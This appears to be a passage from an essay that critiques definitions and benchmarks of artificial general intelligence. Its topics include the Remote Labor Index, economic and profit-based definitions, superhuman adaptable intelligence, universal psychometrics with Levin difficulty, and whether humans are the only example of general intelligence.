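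A well-educated adult would probably do very badly on this index. The projects come from 23 categories of work, including architecture, animation and audio production, and few people can work professionally in more than one or two. Fable 5.2's 41.3% is therefore probably higher than any one person could score without retraining, though far below what the freelancers achieved together. "Human level" on this index means the level of a whole workforce, rather than of one person as in the educated-adult definition.

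The effort a project takes a person also does not predict how hard it is for a machine. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects took people longer. A professional can sometimes transcribe music quickly, but the models still could not do it. They could finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

A perfect score would not satisfy OpenAI's definition, because the index leaves out physical work, teamwork and any work that requires talking to the client. OpenAI's definition leaves out unpaid work, so childcare counts when a nanny does it but not when a parent does. Profit would be an even worse measure. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

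### When the economy changes

If tasks are weighted by current spending, a system's score can fall because it succeeds. Suppose people spend $50 million on translation and $50 million on plumbing, and a system can do all of the translation but none of the plumbing. It can do 50% of the work by value. If automation then makes translation 90% cheaper and people buy as much of both services as before, translation accounts for $5 million of the $55 million spent. The system's share drops to about 9%, although it can do the same work as before.

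The Remote Labor Index avoids this by keeping both the projects and the prices people charged for them fixed. But a fixed list gradually stops matching what clients want. This may already be happening on Upwork. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Siddiq and Zhang of 49,610 freelancers, in which demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, reports that clients are also combining tasks in new ways, so the projects are changing as well as their prices.

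Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer. When the electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, they could retrain, and the calculator could not do their new jobs. An AI that could do all current remote work would probably have many of the same general skills as people, so it could learn the new jobs too. This is plausible, and researchers could test it on kinds of projects that did not exist when developers built the system.

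In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) expects AI systems to gain economically useful abilities faster than people find new advantages over them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells such systems, but the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year fits the prediction. However, scores on old projects may not measure how fast people invent new ones.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody can assess OpenAI's definition, because the set of tasks keeps growing. Adding a date would solve this problem. "Most of the work that people did for pay in 2025" is a stable standard, although it would matter less each year. Without a date, a machine could count as AGI one year and not the next, even if it got no worse.

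### Useful tasks beyond human ability

SAI isn't limited to what humans can do. Goldfeder and colleagues reject Chollet's advice to measure progress specifically against human intelligence, because people can't do many tasks that matter to them, such as predicting how proteins fold. They also argue that humans are specialised, so they are unwilling to call any such system "general".

They say the utility requirement is meant to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless tasks. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible definitions of utility, but leave the choice to others, calling it largely separate from their argument. This seems wrong, because utility determines which tasks beyond human ability count. If it means economic value, SAI has the same problem with changing prices as OpenAI's definition. If it means social agreement, someone has to specify which society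 and how much agreement.

The phrase "tasks with human utility", used elsewhere in the paper, suggests that the interests are human ones. Folding proteins would then count, but a task that mattered only to bats would not. So SAI keeps a human frame of interests. It also keeps more of the human frame of abilities than the paper suggests, since a system has to learn to beat people at everything they can do, and checking this requires measuring people. The version in the abstract is less demanding and covers only "anything important that we can do". Memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards is probably included in the first version but not in the abstract's.

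Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring how fast a system learns new tasks, which is close to Chollet's efficiency of acquiring skills. They think this avoids an endless checklist of skills. The measure rewards a system that can learn what it doesn't yet know, but an examiner still has to choose the tasks and combine the results, and a program might learn a new card game in minutes but need months for a new language. Speed also needs a unit. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC games in fewer actions than people but at a much higher cost in dollars, so whether it counts as faster than people depends on which unit is used.

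Goldfeder and colleagues say a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. SAI is arguably feasible, since different copies of a system could specialise in different tasks. But it can't yet be assessed, because nobody can check whether a system has learned the useful tasks until someone specifies them.

### Tests for any kind of mind

A test designed for people can mislead when a machine takes it. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of about 1,000 lines that scored close to the human average on several IQ tests, although it could do almost nothing else. Psychologists find IQ scores informative because people who score well usually have many other abilities, but a program that scores well may lack them.

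The Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has argued for universal psychometrics, which aims to measure people, animals, machines and groups with the same methods. He makes the argument most fully in his 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds*. An examiner may have to change how a task looks and what the reward is. For example, an ape might solve a problem on a touchscreen for fruit, while a program receives the same problem as numbers.

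Difficulty also needs a definition that doesn't depend on how many people succeed. Hernández-Orallo bases it on the simplest program that does the task acceptably well, measured by both its length and its running time. A standard formula by the mathematician Leonid Levin adds the program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps therefore has a difficulty of 20 + 10 = 30. On this scale, Legg and Hutter's intricate environment that always gives the maximum reward is very easy, because any behaviour solves it.

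This improves on judging every mind by human norms, but it still needs a frame of reference. The length of a program depends on the reference machine. Two tasks of equal difficulty can also require different abilities, such as remembering a long list and planning a route, and combining those abilities into a single score requires weighting them. The methods are universal in that anything can take the tests, but the tests don't necessarily cover every task.

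### Generalising from one example

Hendrycks and colleagues justify their battery by calling humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". But one example doesn't show which of its features are essential. Someone who had seen only birds fly might think that flight required feathers and flapping wings, though bats have no feathers and aeroplanes don't flap.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (July 2026) tries to avoid this problem by listing only what any general intelligence would need. It keeps a property if a system without it could not master some substantial class of tasks, and if at least two independent fields of research support it. It reduces 30 candidates to 23 requirements, using evidence from AI research, anthropology, law and economics.

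One of these is symbol grounding, meaning that a system's words and symbols have to connect to things in the world. The paper argues that human concepts grow out of bodily experience, that an agent without grounded symbols couldn't be a witness or sign a contract, and that markets need information about real conditions. These points support the idea that people need grounded symbols to live as they do, but they are much weaker evidence about what other minds need. An octopus can't sign a contract either, but that has more to do with human institutions than with what it can learn.

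Requiring two fields doesn't solve the problem, because anthropology, law and economics all study humans. Combining them may give a more reliable description of humans, but it doesn't show whether that description applies to other minds. A mathematical proof is better evidence because it can cover minds that nobody has encountered. For example, the no-free-lunch theorems show that any learner that beats chance on unseen cases needs an inductive bias suited to them. But such results are too general to produce anything like a list of 23 requirements.

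The number of examples also depends on the definition. If general intelligence means matching an educated adult, humans are by definition the only living things that have it. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general, which leaves them with no examples. On Legg and Hutter's scale, a rat and a simple table learner both have some degree of general intelligence, so researchers can use the scale to compare many kinds of agent.

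AI systems are starting to provide a partial second example of general intelligence. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which shows that a system can be good at mathematics without storing such memories. It doesn't show that general intelligence can do without them, since their absence may be one reason why GPT-5 fell short. Differences between these systems and people can show that a human trait is unnecessary for some ability, but resemblances may simply come from the human text the systems learn from.
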